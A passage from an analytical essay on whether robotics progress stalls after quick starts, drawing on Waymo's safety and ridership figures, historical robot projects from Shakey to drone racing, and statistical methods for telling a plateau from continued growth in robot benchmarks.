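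Driverless taxis nevertheless exist, and Waymo runs the largest American service. It operated in 14 cities at the start of September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Las Vegas soon became the 15th, and the fleet had more than 4,000 vehicles in total, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five of its existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Amazon's Zoox has a much smaller service in Las Vegas and San Francisco. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide carry paying passengers outside the United States.

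### Why each improvement costs more than the last

According to Understanding AI, the biggest obstacle may be the enormous number of edge cases, unusual situations that a car has to recognise and handle. Some are hard to anticipate. Brooks describes a Waymo car that kept trying to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while a nine-foot load stuck out from the back. He walked towards the car three times to keep it back.

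An invented example shows why such cases slow progress. Suppose a car fails in 11,110 kinds of unusual situation, some much rarer than others, and engineers fix the most common ones first.

| Kinds of situation | The car meets each kind once every | Average distance between failures after fixing them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 miles | 900 miles |
| 100 | 100,000 miles | 9,000 miles |
| 1,000 | 10 million miles | 100,000 miles |
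| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | no failures left |

The car starts with one failure every 90 miles. Each tenfold improvement requires ten times as many fixes, and the engineers have to drive a hundred times as far to encounter a given situation. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.5, which is better than most of the exponents Sartor and Thompson found for robots.

Suppose the company has 100 test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year. Together they cover 100,000 miles in about a week. If repairs took no time, the distance between failures could rise from 90 miles to 9,000 in that week. The next tenfold gain would take two years, and the rarest group of failures would take about 200 years to find. Someone who extrapolated from the first week alone would wrongly forecast a finished car within a month.

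Simulation can shorten this, and one fix may solve several related problems, but some situations affect the whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request for confirmation. Those requests are harmless on an ordinary day, but that Saturday the cars sent so many at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

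### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Rare failures are also slow to measure. If a car has on average $\lambda$ failures per mile, the probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a company needs enough failure-free miles to make this probability 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

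It therefore has to drive about three times the target interval without a failure. If it fails once, it has to drive about 4.7 times the interval in total.

Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where its cars operate would have one crash with an injury every 265,000 miles, and one with a serious or fatal injury every 4.8 million. The table also includes 100 million miles, roughly the American average per road death. The last column uses the 51 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in its five main areas between April and June 2026.

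| Target interval | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 test cars | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265,000 miles | 0.8 million | 2 months | under 2 days |
| 4.8 million miles | 14 million | 3 years | 26 days |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 60 years | 18 months |

Driving these distances would show only that the car is no worse than a human driver, and a major software change during the test would, strictly speaking, restart the count. A small company can't drive the distances in the last two rows in any reasonable time, while a company with a large fleet can measure its safety almost as a by-product of normal operation. Even so, Clubic notes that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately.

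### How fast did the cars improve?

For years the usual measure of progress was the disengagement rate. California has required companies that test with a safety driver to report their mileage and how often the driver or the system ended autonomous driving. Companies had some freedom over which events to count, and cautious drivers take over more often, but the routes affect the rate even more.

Suppose a car's driver has to take over every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and every 1,000 miles downtown. If the car drives 100,000 miles in each, it has 110 disengagements, or one every 1,800 miles. If the company shifts to 180,000 suburban miles and 20,000 downtown miles the next year, the total falls to 38, or one every 5,300 miles. The reported miles per disengagement nearly triple, even though the car hasn't changed. Taxis with nobody at the wheel can't have this kind of disengagement, so the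 reports are least informative about the most advanced cars.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates how fast Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, has improved. It takes the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects owners' reports, and gives city and highway miles equal weight. It then converts distance to time, assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and multiplies by $\ln 2$ to get the 50% time horizon. With one disengagement every 200 miles, for example, the average gap would be five hours and the time horizon about three and a half hours.

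By this measure, Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or 52%. METR's main series for software doubled every seven months, or about 1.7 doublings a year. METR saw no sign that growth in driving was slower than exponential, so progress was slow on a logarithmic scale but did not plateau. The data are biased, because owners may use the system only where they trust it. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate its rate of improvement. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, and METR says it is unclear how to interpret this.

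Going from one failure every 132 miles to one every 265,000 requires 11 doublings. That would take about four years at the pace of the desert races and about 18 years at Tesla's pace. The comparison is loose, because getting stuck in sand is a different kind of failure from injuring someone, but it shows how a forecaster could have been impressed by an 18-fold gain and overlooked that another 2,000-fold gain was still needed.

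Waymo's crash figures show a high level of safety but no clear trend. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023, 85% lower than the 2.80 for human drivers. By June 2026 the company's figures were 0.67 for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% lower. The human benchmarks differ, so the two results aren't quite comparable. The earlier rate is also based on only about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.2, so the cars may have become safer or less safe since then.

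Waymo made those comparisons itself, but independent research supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, counted the crashes a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. So here too, a company could change its overall rate just by driving more in one city than another. The institute couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage.

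### Ability, permission and cost

If Waymo's cars were already much safer than people in 2023, poor driving can't fully explain why they were in so few cities. Some of the largest American cities have been reluctant to allow them because officials worry about disrupted traffic and lost jobs, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Federal agencies have investigated how the cars behave around school buses. These obstacles are political and legal, but technical failures often cause them. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall crash statistics understate traffic jams and other embarrassing incidents, which are what city councils hear about.

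The case of Cruise, Waymo's former rival, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of the slowdown. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. The company was not fully open about its safety problems, and the accident led to a loss of trust. Its owner, General Motors, suspended the service and closed it a year later for financial reasons.

Operating the cars has its own costs. When a passenger leaves a door open, a taxi driver closes it, but Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to do it. Other people clean and charge the cars. Remote employees give guidance when a car gets stuck, which makes rare situations less dangerous but requires somebody to be on duty. Brooks says people believe the cars need this help every few miles, although the companies don't publish a rate. He expects the need for human help to decide whether the business can make a profit.

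The number of vehicles also seems to have limited growth. In May 2025, Waymo had 1,500 cars and provided about 250,000 rides a week. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* puts the fleet at about 3,000 and weekly rides at 500,000 in early 2026. Both pairs of figures give about 167 rides per car per week, which contradicts the article's suggestion that each car was doing more work. Rides doubled because the fleet doubled, so their growth mostly reflects how fast Waymo could build, license and maintain cars.

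Technical problems sometimes hold back the service directly. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities so it could improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, a newspaper report on the Phoenix crash figures. Federal records showed no incidents involving freeway construction there.

### Is manipulation where driving was in 2015?

In a blog post that Understanding AI quotes, the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins say that in robot manipulation "it feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". They acknowledge that folding a shirt seemed basically impossible for a robot five years ago and is now routine, but note that dozens of driving start-ups also had impressive demonstrations in the mid-2010s. Brooks similarly wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in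 less than ten years.

If robot manipulation followed the same timetable from 2026, the first unsupervised public service would arrive in about 2031, and a service at roughly Waymo's present scale in about 2037. These dates are based on one precedent from a different kind of machine, so they could easily be off by many years.

The most important difference between self-driving cars and warehouse robots is how much harm a mistake can do. A warehouse owner may accept one dropped box in a thousand. Showing that a robot is this reliable takes 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 33 hours at 40 seconds an attempt. A driving company needs 14 million miles to show that its cars match human drivers on serious injuries. A robot arm can also usually stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, whereas a car that stops may block a road. Warehouse owners can prevent many unusual situations by rearranging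 the shelves, but driving companies can't rearrange city streets.

This argument is much weaker for humanoids near people. A legged robot that loses power falls over, and Agility Robotics still keeps its deployed humanoids in enclosures away from workers. Another manufacturer, 1X, has excluded families with young children from its home tests. Manipulation is also more varied than driving. A car has a steering wheel, an accelerator and brakes, and nearly all its work is one task with written rules. A household robot has to make a bed, wash a pan and open a jar, and each of these tasks has its own rare failures.

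The learning methods differ too. In 2015 engineers programmed much of a car's behaviour by hand, while today's robot models learn from broad data. If one correction also solved nine related problems, the third group in the invented example would need 100 fixes instead of 1,000. But Tesla's system also relies heavily on neural networks and a very large fleet, and it improved by only about 50% a year, which is a reason for caution. Learned systems are also harder to debug, since there may be no line of code to correct. Still, a manipulation robot that has to be right 99.9% of the time could become useful long before it reaches the slow part of the curve.

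### A plateau or a delay?

Waymo's service was in one metropolitan area in both 2020 and 2021, which would have looked like a plateau to anyone counting cities. By the end of 2025 it was in five. In January 2026 Brooks, who is usually more cautious than the industry, thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten that year. By September it was in 15.

The growth in weekly rides looks different depending on the scale.

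| Date | Weekly rides | Rides added | Doubling time over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 11 months |

eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* took the first and third of these figures and forecast a million weekly rides by early 2026 if the rate continued. The real number was half that. Growth had slowed sharply on a logarithmic scale, although Waymo added more rides than in any earlier period. In September Infobae still gave the figure as more than 500,000, which may be a rounded minimum.

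Waymo's mileage seems to show an even clearer plateau. Its cars had driven a total of 96 million driverless miles by June 2025 (EVMagz), 127 million by September (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and 170.7 million by December (Chowdhry, *Waymo*, 2026). Waymo reported 220.6 million by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June. That is about 31, 44, 50 and 51 million miles in successive quarters, so growth in quarterly mileage fell from 41% to 14% to 2%.

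Most of the last slowdown could come from how Waymo counts miles. The totals leave out the newer cities, where much of the expansion happened. The March update was also the first to include Atlanta, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so that quarter's increase probably contains some miles from 2025. If it contains four million of them, growth in the last quarter was 10% instead of 2%.

Taxi services in selected cities are better described as delayed, since the service people expected around 2020 now exists and is growing. No private car can yet drive itself anywhere, and the companies trying to make one have missed their deadlines without setting new ones that deserve much confidence. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year in its five main areas, or roughly one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive. If that mileage doubled every year, it would equal today's American traffic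 in about 2040.

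## Where else did robotics progress slow, and where did it continue?

Self-driving cars are only one precedent, so they can't show whether robotics progress usually slows after a quick start. Robots have also made quick starts with painted boxes, towels, disaster drills, warehouse shelves and a Rubik's cube, and the next step usually took longer than people had hoped. Walking robots and racing drones, however, kept improving for years.

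### Shakey and the painted boxes

Shakey was a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors like a cat's whiskers. The American research institute SRI worked on it from 1966 to 1972, largely with military money. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the team's reports, the first of which set the goal of a machine that could function independently "in realistic environments".

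SRI completed one version of the robot Shakey in 1969 and a far more advanced one in 1971, mainly by improving the programs and replacing the computer. The second version could plan, work around an unexpected obstacle and, in a limited way, learn. In one test, the researchers told Shakey to block a doorway with a box, then put another box in its path. Shakey photographed the obstacle, worked out its size and position, and added it to its map. It then took another route by putting different doors and rooms into the same five-step plan. For its next task, it reused four of those steps.

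Expectations for Shakey were high. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* recalls that Life magazine called the robot the "first electronic person" in 1970. But Shakey's surroundings were much simpler than a person's. The objects were boxes and wedges painted red, grey or white, the floor tiles had no visible markings, and uniform lighting removed nearly all shadows. The team had also decided at the start to leave out delicate grasping and extensive vision research to concentrate on planning. It wrote that its main lesson about vision was how complex the problem becomes in the real world, and it called its own first step towards a general ability "very small indeed".

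Other laboratories built robots and programs for "block worlds", simple table tops with coloured blocks to move and stack. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill spent two months reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council. In his survey, reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, he wrote that early enthusiasm for robots with eyes, hands and common sense had been "gravely disappointed". Computers took a long time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a plain background. Programs solved block puzzles only if their programmers had built in a lot of knowledge about that kind of puzzle.

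Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step and its computer checks 1,000 plans a second, checking every five-step plan takes 100 seconds, but checking every 12-step plan takes about 32 years. In the same 32 years, a computer a thousand times as fast could check plans only three steps longer.

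John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objects in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories leave no place for studying problem solving for its own sake. He adds that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed methods to reduce it. But he concedes that some colleagues had published mistaken predictions of what computers would achieve and when, and he calls AI research "only moderately successful". He also complains of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and writes a paper that hardly explains how. Forecasters can plot such a result, but it gives them little reason to expect another.

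Lighthill's report caused a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Shakey, an American project, had already finished when the report appeared in early 1973. In Britain, nobody can now tell how much of the slowdown came from the difficulty of the problem and how much from the shortage of money. Nilsson wrote in 1984 that smaller and cheaper computers had made autonomous robots much more realistic, and that several new projects were under way. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) compares the dispute over Lighthill's report with today's argument about whether AI is a technological leap or a financial bubble.

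### Twenty minutes for a towel

In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got a robot to fold towels it hadn't seen before. It was a prototype of the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels made by Willow Garage. Ness (2010), in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, reports that the robot succeeded in all 50 attempts, with towels of different sizes, colours and materials. Fifty successes in a row suggest a true success rate of at least 94%. The university presented this as an important step towards a robot that could make the bed or do the laundry.

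The robot was reliable but extremely slow. It took 20 minutes to fold a towel, according to NPR's *Robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015). The University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) explains why. To find a corner, the robot compared pairs of photographs pixel by pixel, which took two or three seconds a pair. It needed many pairs from different angles, so finding one corner could take five minutes, and then it had to find a second. The team's next method needed only the outline and lowest point of the hanging cloth. The robot used a built-in model of how cloth hangs to rule out possibilities until it identified what it was holding and where.

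By 2015 the robot had folded a towel in a minute and a half, about 13 times as fast as at first. At the same rate of improvement, the time would have fallen to 2.4 seconds by 2022. The system in *SpeedFolding* (2022) took just under two minutes on average, though it folded garments from any starting position, which is harder than folding towels.

| Year | Items | Time per item | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
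| 2010 | Unfamiliar towels | 20 min | 50 of 50 |
| 2015 | Towels | 1.5 min | – |
| 2022 | Crumpled garments | under 2 min | 93% |
| January 2026 | Trousers | – | 14 of 20 |
| October 2026 | 33 garments of six types | – | 75.2% |

The success rates fall over the years because researchers kept choosing harder items. *SpeedFolding* compares its 30 to 40 folds an hour with three to six for earlier systems, including the one from 2010. But folding a towel every minute and a half is also 40 an hour, so progress after 2015 was mostly in the variety of items rather than in speed.

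Cloth slowed progress because its shape is unpredictable. According to the Berkeley team, ordinary industrial techniques could already fold a towel that started in a known position, but the hard part was getting it into that position from a heap. A method that worked for towels also didn't work for the next item, and in 2015 the robot could still get stuck on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie.

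Progress resumed when robots began to learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers had written for each shape. *SpeedFolding* learned from 4,300 actions that people had labelled or the robot had tried by itself. The laundry test in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) covers 11 types of laundry, from towels to underwear, and allows 500 seconds per item. An easier version, with only T-shirts and shorts, allows 200 seconds.

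Newer systems still fail often, but researchers know more about where they fail. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), a robot made the first fold in a pair of trousers in 18 of 20 attempts and the second in only 14. Whenever the second fold worked, the robot also put the trousers in the right place. A common cause of failure is that robots carry on after missing or dropping the cloth. The system in *FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks each grasp, goes back if it failed, and tries again at a different spot. It succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method, and the underlying policy needed no retraining.

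Simulated cloth is also becoming useful. In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) describes a garment-folding contest where he came first of 62 teams in simulation and second in the final on real robots. He had to match the simulated cameras to the real ones and have people correct the robot during training. He warns that he can't say which parts of his method were necessary. In its February 2026 survey, Epoch AI still classed laundry among the tasks that work in the laboratory, almost 16 years after a robot first folded towels.

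### Disaster drills, crowded shelves and a Rubik's cube

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, DARPA organised a contest for robots that could help in a disaster. In the December 2013 trials, the robots had up to half an hour for each of eight tasks, such as opening doors and turning valves, and safety lines caught those that fell. The best team scored 27 of 32 points, which raised hopes for the finals in June 2015. In the finals, the robots had one hour to do eight tasks in a row, without safety lines.

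Three of the 23 teams completed every task, the fastest in just under 45 minutes. Many robots fell over, and videos of the falls became better known than the winner. But the time limit had dropped from four hours to one, so an unchanged robot could have done much worse in 2015 than in 2013. Human operators also guided the robots over a connection that the organisers deliberately disrupted, so the results depended on the operators as well as the robots.

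The contest ended there, and the rescue robots people had hoped for didn't follow quickly. Better motors and balance learned in simulation have since solved much of the walking problem, as the humanoid half marathons show, but robots still have difficulty with doors, tools and rubble.

Amazon's picking contests had a clearer commercial purpose. Robots had to take particular products from a crowded shelf, a job that warehouse workers do all day. The winner in 2015 picked ten of 12 items in 20 minutes, or 30 an hour. The next year's winner reached about 100 an hour, while a person managed about 400. If the robots' rate had grown by the same factor again, it would have reached around 330. In 2017, however, Amazon made the contest harder by including products that the teams saw only shortly before their turn, and it didn't hold another.

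On a chart of contest results, progress stops in 2017. The work moved to companies, which combined suction grippers with learned vision and arranged their warehouses to suit the robots. By 2026, picking varied items in warehouses was the only manipulation task in Epoch AI's survey that had reached commercial use. The contests can therefore illustrate a slowdown if the account ends in 2017, or lasting improvement if it continues to 2026. Brooks warns that ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds, and that people often assume they are the same. Publicity about warehouse picking faded years before the robots became common.

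OpenAI's robot hand also became famous before it had a practical use. In 2018 it learned in simulation to turn a block in its fingers, and in 2019 it solved a Rubik's cube one-handed. During training, the researchers randomly varied friction, weight and other properties of the simulation so that the real world would be like one more variation. An ordinary program worked out the moves, so the robot had to learn only how to handle the cube.

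The hand succeeded in six of ten attempts when the solution needed 15 turns, and in two of ten with the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. If every turn were equally difficult, 60% success over 15 turns would imply about 97% success per turn, and therefore about 41% over 26 turns. Two successes in ten are compatible with a 41% success rate, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that later turns were harder.

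OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that research moved faster in areas with plenty of data, which robotics lacked. Nobody knows whether the robot hand's results would have levelled off if the work had continued. The closure shows only that OpenAI stopped funding the work, although the team might have survived if useful dexterity had seemed close.

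### Legs and racing drones

Simulation worked much better for walking robots than for handling cloth. Walking robots had existed for decades, but engineers had to work out much of their movement by hand, and observers expected progress on rough ground to stay slow. From about 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich trained control programs for a four-legged robot, ANYmal, in simulation and then ran them on the real machine. By 2022, ANYmal had hiked up a hill near Zurich and back in 78 minutes, roughly the time recommended for people.

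A legged robot is mostly rigid, and its engineers can measure the weight and motor strength of each part. Its feet touch the ground briefly, and it can often correct one bad step with the next, so a simulator doesn't have to predict every contact exactly. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and falls don't damage them. Training in simulation has also worked for other machines, including robots with different numbers of legs. Progress has continued into 2026, though it may slow when motors reach their heat or strength limits, which more simulated practice can't raise.

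Drone racing followed a similar course. Drones race through a series of gates, and for years human pilots were much faster than autonomous systems. In 2023 an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich beat three human champions, winning 15 of 25 races. That record alone doesn't prove it was the better racer, since the 95% interval for its chance of winning runs from 41% to 77%. But in April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single forward-facing camera, beat human champions in a competition in Abu Dhabi.

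The Zurich team used measurements from real flights to correct the simulator's errors in modelling the drone's movement and its estimates of its own position. Racing drones are also easier to simulate than household robots because they avoid touching anything, so the simulator doesn't have to model grip or soft materials. The result is weak evidence about whether drones can land on a crowded pavement and hand over a parcel.

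### Does Moravec's paradox predict any of this?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but not a one-year-old's perception and movement. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Pieter Abbeel, who led the towel project, told NPR that the skills children learn by the age of ten are the hardest to give a robot.

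Moravec's idea fits several of the slowdowns. Shakey's planner worked better than its vision, and finding the corner of a towel was harder than folding it. OpenAI's robot hand is a very good example, since a computer could easily work out how to solve the cube, but holding it was difficult. Moravec published his argument long after Shakey, though, so Shakey can't count as a successful prediction.

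Progress in robot walking is hard to reconcile with the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. Animals walked long before any had hands that could fold cloth, so walking should be at least as hard for robots as folding cloth, but it improved much sooner. Fast flight is also an ancient skill, and drones now do it at champion level. The paradox also doesn't predict the other disappointments Lighthill described, in machine translation and theorem proving, because neither involves movement.

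Moravec's contrast also doesn't explain timing, such as why towel folding should become 13 times as fast in five years or why garment folding should take another decade. It is a sensible warning to someone who thinks a robot that plans well will soon tidy a house, but a forecaster needs something more specific. Whether a simulator can reproduce the task's physical contacts is a better guide, at least in these cases. It correctly places legged robots and drones ahead of robot hands and cloth handling.

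### What the lasting cases have in common

The table compares the cases. Warehouse picking has a single row because the contests and the commercial robots are parts of the same story.

| Case | Did the test resemble the real task? | Was simulation accurate enough? | Did the method transfer? | Did funding continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey | No | Shakey didn't train in simulation | Planning did; vision hardly | Project ended in 1972 |
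| Towel folding | For towels, not for other laundry | Not for many years | Poorly to other items | Yes |
| DARPA's disaster contest | Partly | Partly, for balance | Better for walking than for using tools | Contest ended in 2015 |
| Warehouse picking | Closely | Less important | Yes, to similar warehouses | Yes, from companies |
| OpenAI's hand | No practical task | Partly | The training method did | Team closed by 2021 |
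| Walking and running | Yes, for moving around | Yes | Yes, to other bodies | Yes |
| Drone racing | The race was the task | Yes, with corrections from real flights | Unclear outside racing | Yes |

Accurate simulation helped most where robots needed enormous amounts of practice. Picking robots could do without it because a warehouse can collect real attempts all day and a dropped box usually does little harm. Simulation and warehouse work both gave developers many low-risk attempts under conditions close to those of the final job. The towel robot had neither at first. At 20 minutes a towel, it could make only 72 attempts a day, even working without a break.

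Realistic tests help because a higher score on them means more useful work. The shelves in Amazon's test resembled the company's own, whereas Shakey's painted boxes left out most of what makes an office difficult. But realism isn't enough, since success with real towels still didn't carry over to socks. For a household robot, transfer to new items probably matters more than further improvement on familiar ones.

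Every case of lasting progress also had continued funding, but that funding was partly a result of success. Investors kept paying for walking robots because the robots kept getting better. With another ten years of funding, Shakey's team would still have had very slow computers, though it might have found better methods. The table can't separate such effects because it has only seven rows of rough judgements.

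### Slowdowns are easier to remember

Four or five of these seven cases are slowdowns, depending on how one counts warehouse picking. This doesn't show that more than half of all quick starts in robotics fade, since Shakey, the falling humanoids and the Rubik's cube are famous partly because people expected so much from them.

Suppose 100 robot projects make fast progress at first, and 30 of them then slow down. If historians write about half of the slowdowns but only a tenth of the lasting successes, their readers will hear about 15 slowdowns and seven successes, so slowdowns will seem to make up 68% of cases instead of 30%. The bias can also run the other way, because many projects stall without anyone writing about them, while companies advertise their successes for years.

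Lasting improvement tends to stop attracting attention. Brooks gives an example from outside robotics, the Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions in January 2018, and 582 times by January 2026. He calculates that launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, admits he hadn't foreseen this growth, and notes that each launch is now unremarkable.

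## Which new results would separate a plateau from continued growth?

Past cases can suggest how likely a slowdown is, but we need a new test to find out whether a particular kind of robot is still improving. The test is much more informative if forecasters write down their predictions before they see the result, because it is hard to judge afterwards how impressive a result is. Hausman told Understanding AI that people, himself included, aren't very good at judging progress in robotics.

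### Planning the next test

Suppose a robot clears tables in kitchens it has never seen. Its success rate was 10% in the first year, and its successor's was 25% in the second. Before the third test, the forecaster should fix the tasks, the time limit, the number of attempts and the score.

A new result is informative only if the score depends on the ability in question. Müller (2019), in *Measuring progress in robotics*, uses the term "measure-target confusion" for mistaking progress on a benchmark for progress towards its goal. One way to check a benchmark is to test a deliberately limited model on it. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, built a small model that couldn't read instructions and looked up each task by number instead. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four groups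 of tasks. On the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa it scored 19%, against 79% for the best model, so a high score there is harder to reach by a shortcut.

Next, the forecaster writes down what each hypothesis predicts for the third result. If the odds of success keep growing at a constant rate, the result should be 50%, since the odds tripled from 1/9 to 1/3 and would triple again to 1. The rival hypothesis is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 30%, so the forecaster instead compares the share already reached with the share remaining below the ceiling. That ratio rose tenfold, from 10/20 to 25/5, and another tenfold rise would bring it to 50, or a success rate of 30 × 50/51 = 29.4%.

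The laboratory should then run the old and new robots side by side. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) considers blind testing in random order within one session the most valuable part of his protocol. Suppose the new robot succeeds in 45% of attempts, while the old robot, which succeeded in 25% last year, now succeeds in 35%. The test has probably become easier. The new robot's odds of success are 1.5 times the old robot's, not the 2.5 times that a comparison with last year's score would suggest.

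The laboratory should also publish every attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that only 19.8% of record claims on LIBERO were provably significant. In the other cases, the gain was too small or the published averages weren't enough to determine whether it was significant.

### Weighing the third result

A likelihood ratio states how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of $k$ successes in $n$ independent attempts is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. For nine successes in 20 attempts, or 45%, the ratio is

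$$\frac{0.5^9 \times 0.5^{11}}{0.294^9 \times 0.706^{11}} \approx 2.7.$$

The result is therefore about 2.7 times as probable under continued growth as under the 30% ceiling. With 45 successes in 100 attempts, every exponent is five times as large, so the ratio rises to about 137.

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. Lindy's rule suggests a 50% chance that a one-year-old trend continues for another year. The table also shows a more sceptical prior of 20%.

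| Third result | Likelihood ratio, growth to ceiling | Probability of growth, from 50% | Probability of growth, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 (45%) | 2.7 | 73% | 40% |
| 45 of 100 (45%) | 137 | 99% | 97% |
| 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.7 | 63% | 30% |
| 35 of 100 (35%) | 1/47 | 2% | 0.5% |

A drop from 45 to 40 successes in 100 attempts reduces the ratio from 137 to 1.7. A result of 40% is nearly neutral because the ratio is 1 at about 39%. That result would also be surprising under both hypotheses. A robot with a true success rate of 50% has only about a 3% chance of scoring 40 or fewer, and one with a rate of 29.4% has less than a 2% chance of scoring 40 or more. A forecaster who sees a result of 40% should therefore suspect that neither curve is right.

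A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50% predicts exactly 40%. Someone who expects a plateau rarely knows the ceiling in advance, so a realistic plateau hypothesis has to cover several possible ceilings.

| Ceiling | Predicted third result | Probability of 45 in 100, relative to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.4% | 0.007 |
| 40% | 35.7% | 0.27 |
| 50% | 40.0% | 0.99 |
| 60% | 43.1% | 1.53 |

If the four ceilings are equally likely beforehand, the value for the plateau hypothesis is the average of the last column, 0.70. The likelihood ratio in favour of growth is then 1/0.70, or about 1.4, instead of 137. The result almost rules out a ceiling of 30% but hardly affects the choice between growth and a plateau in general. The forecaster has to set the range of ceilings before the test, since otherwise a believer in the plateau can keep raising the ceiling to fit the results.

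The growth hypothesis's prediction is also imprecise, because it depends on the first two results. If each came from 100 attempts, the 95% interval for the third year's true success rate runs from about 25% to 75%, even if the odds grow at a constant rate. With 1,000 attempts each, it runs from 41% to 59%. More attempts with the old robots can therefore be as useful as more attempts with the new one.

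### When to hold the next test

A test is useful only once the hypotheses' predictions differ by more than the measurement error. The next table gives the approximate number of attempts needed for a 5% chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis, assuming that robots keep improving between the yearly tests and that the first two results are exact.

| Time after the second test | Growth predicts | Ceiling of 30% predicts | Attempts | Ceiling of 60% predicts | Attempts |
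|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30.5% | 27.0% | 1,800 | 29.7% | 39,000 |
| 6 months | 36.6% | 28.2% | 330 | 34.5% | 5,400 |
| 1 year | 50.0% | 29.4% | 60 | 43.1% | 560 |
| 2 years | 75.0% | 29.9% | 12 | 54.1% | 54 |

After three months, detecting even the low ceiling takes 30 times as many attempts as it does after a year. A laboratory that can run 100 attempts should wait a year if it suspects a ceiling near 30%, and closer to two years if the ceiling could be 60%. Somebody who has to order robots in six months should plan for both a plateau and continued growth instead of running an inconclusive test.

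Recording how long each success takes can provide more information per attempt. Arkhangelskiy compared four publicly available robot models moving objects between bins. For each pair of models, he measured the largest gap between their curves of time to success and averaged it over four kinds of object. This distinguished two pairs with 25 to 30 runs per object. He estimates that a pass-or-fail test would need 600 to 1,500 runs to detect a difference of five percentage points. The reduction in runs depends on his data, and the method did not distinguish the two best models. His company also runs the benchmark. The method shows only that two models differ, so detecting a plateau would still take a series of tests.

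### Which other signs help?

A single success rate can't show why progress has slowed. The table ranks seven further signs by how directly they show whether the robots' underlying ability is still growing. The order is a judgement, and the numbers are invented.

| Sign | What it helps to tell apart | Growth | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling of data | A method near its limit and slow data collection | Failure rate of 40%, 32%, 26%, 20% | Failure rate of 40%, 32%, 28%, 26% |
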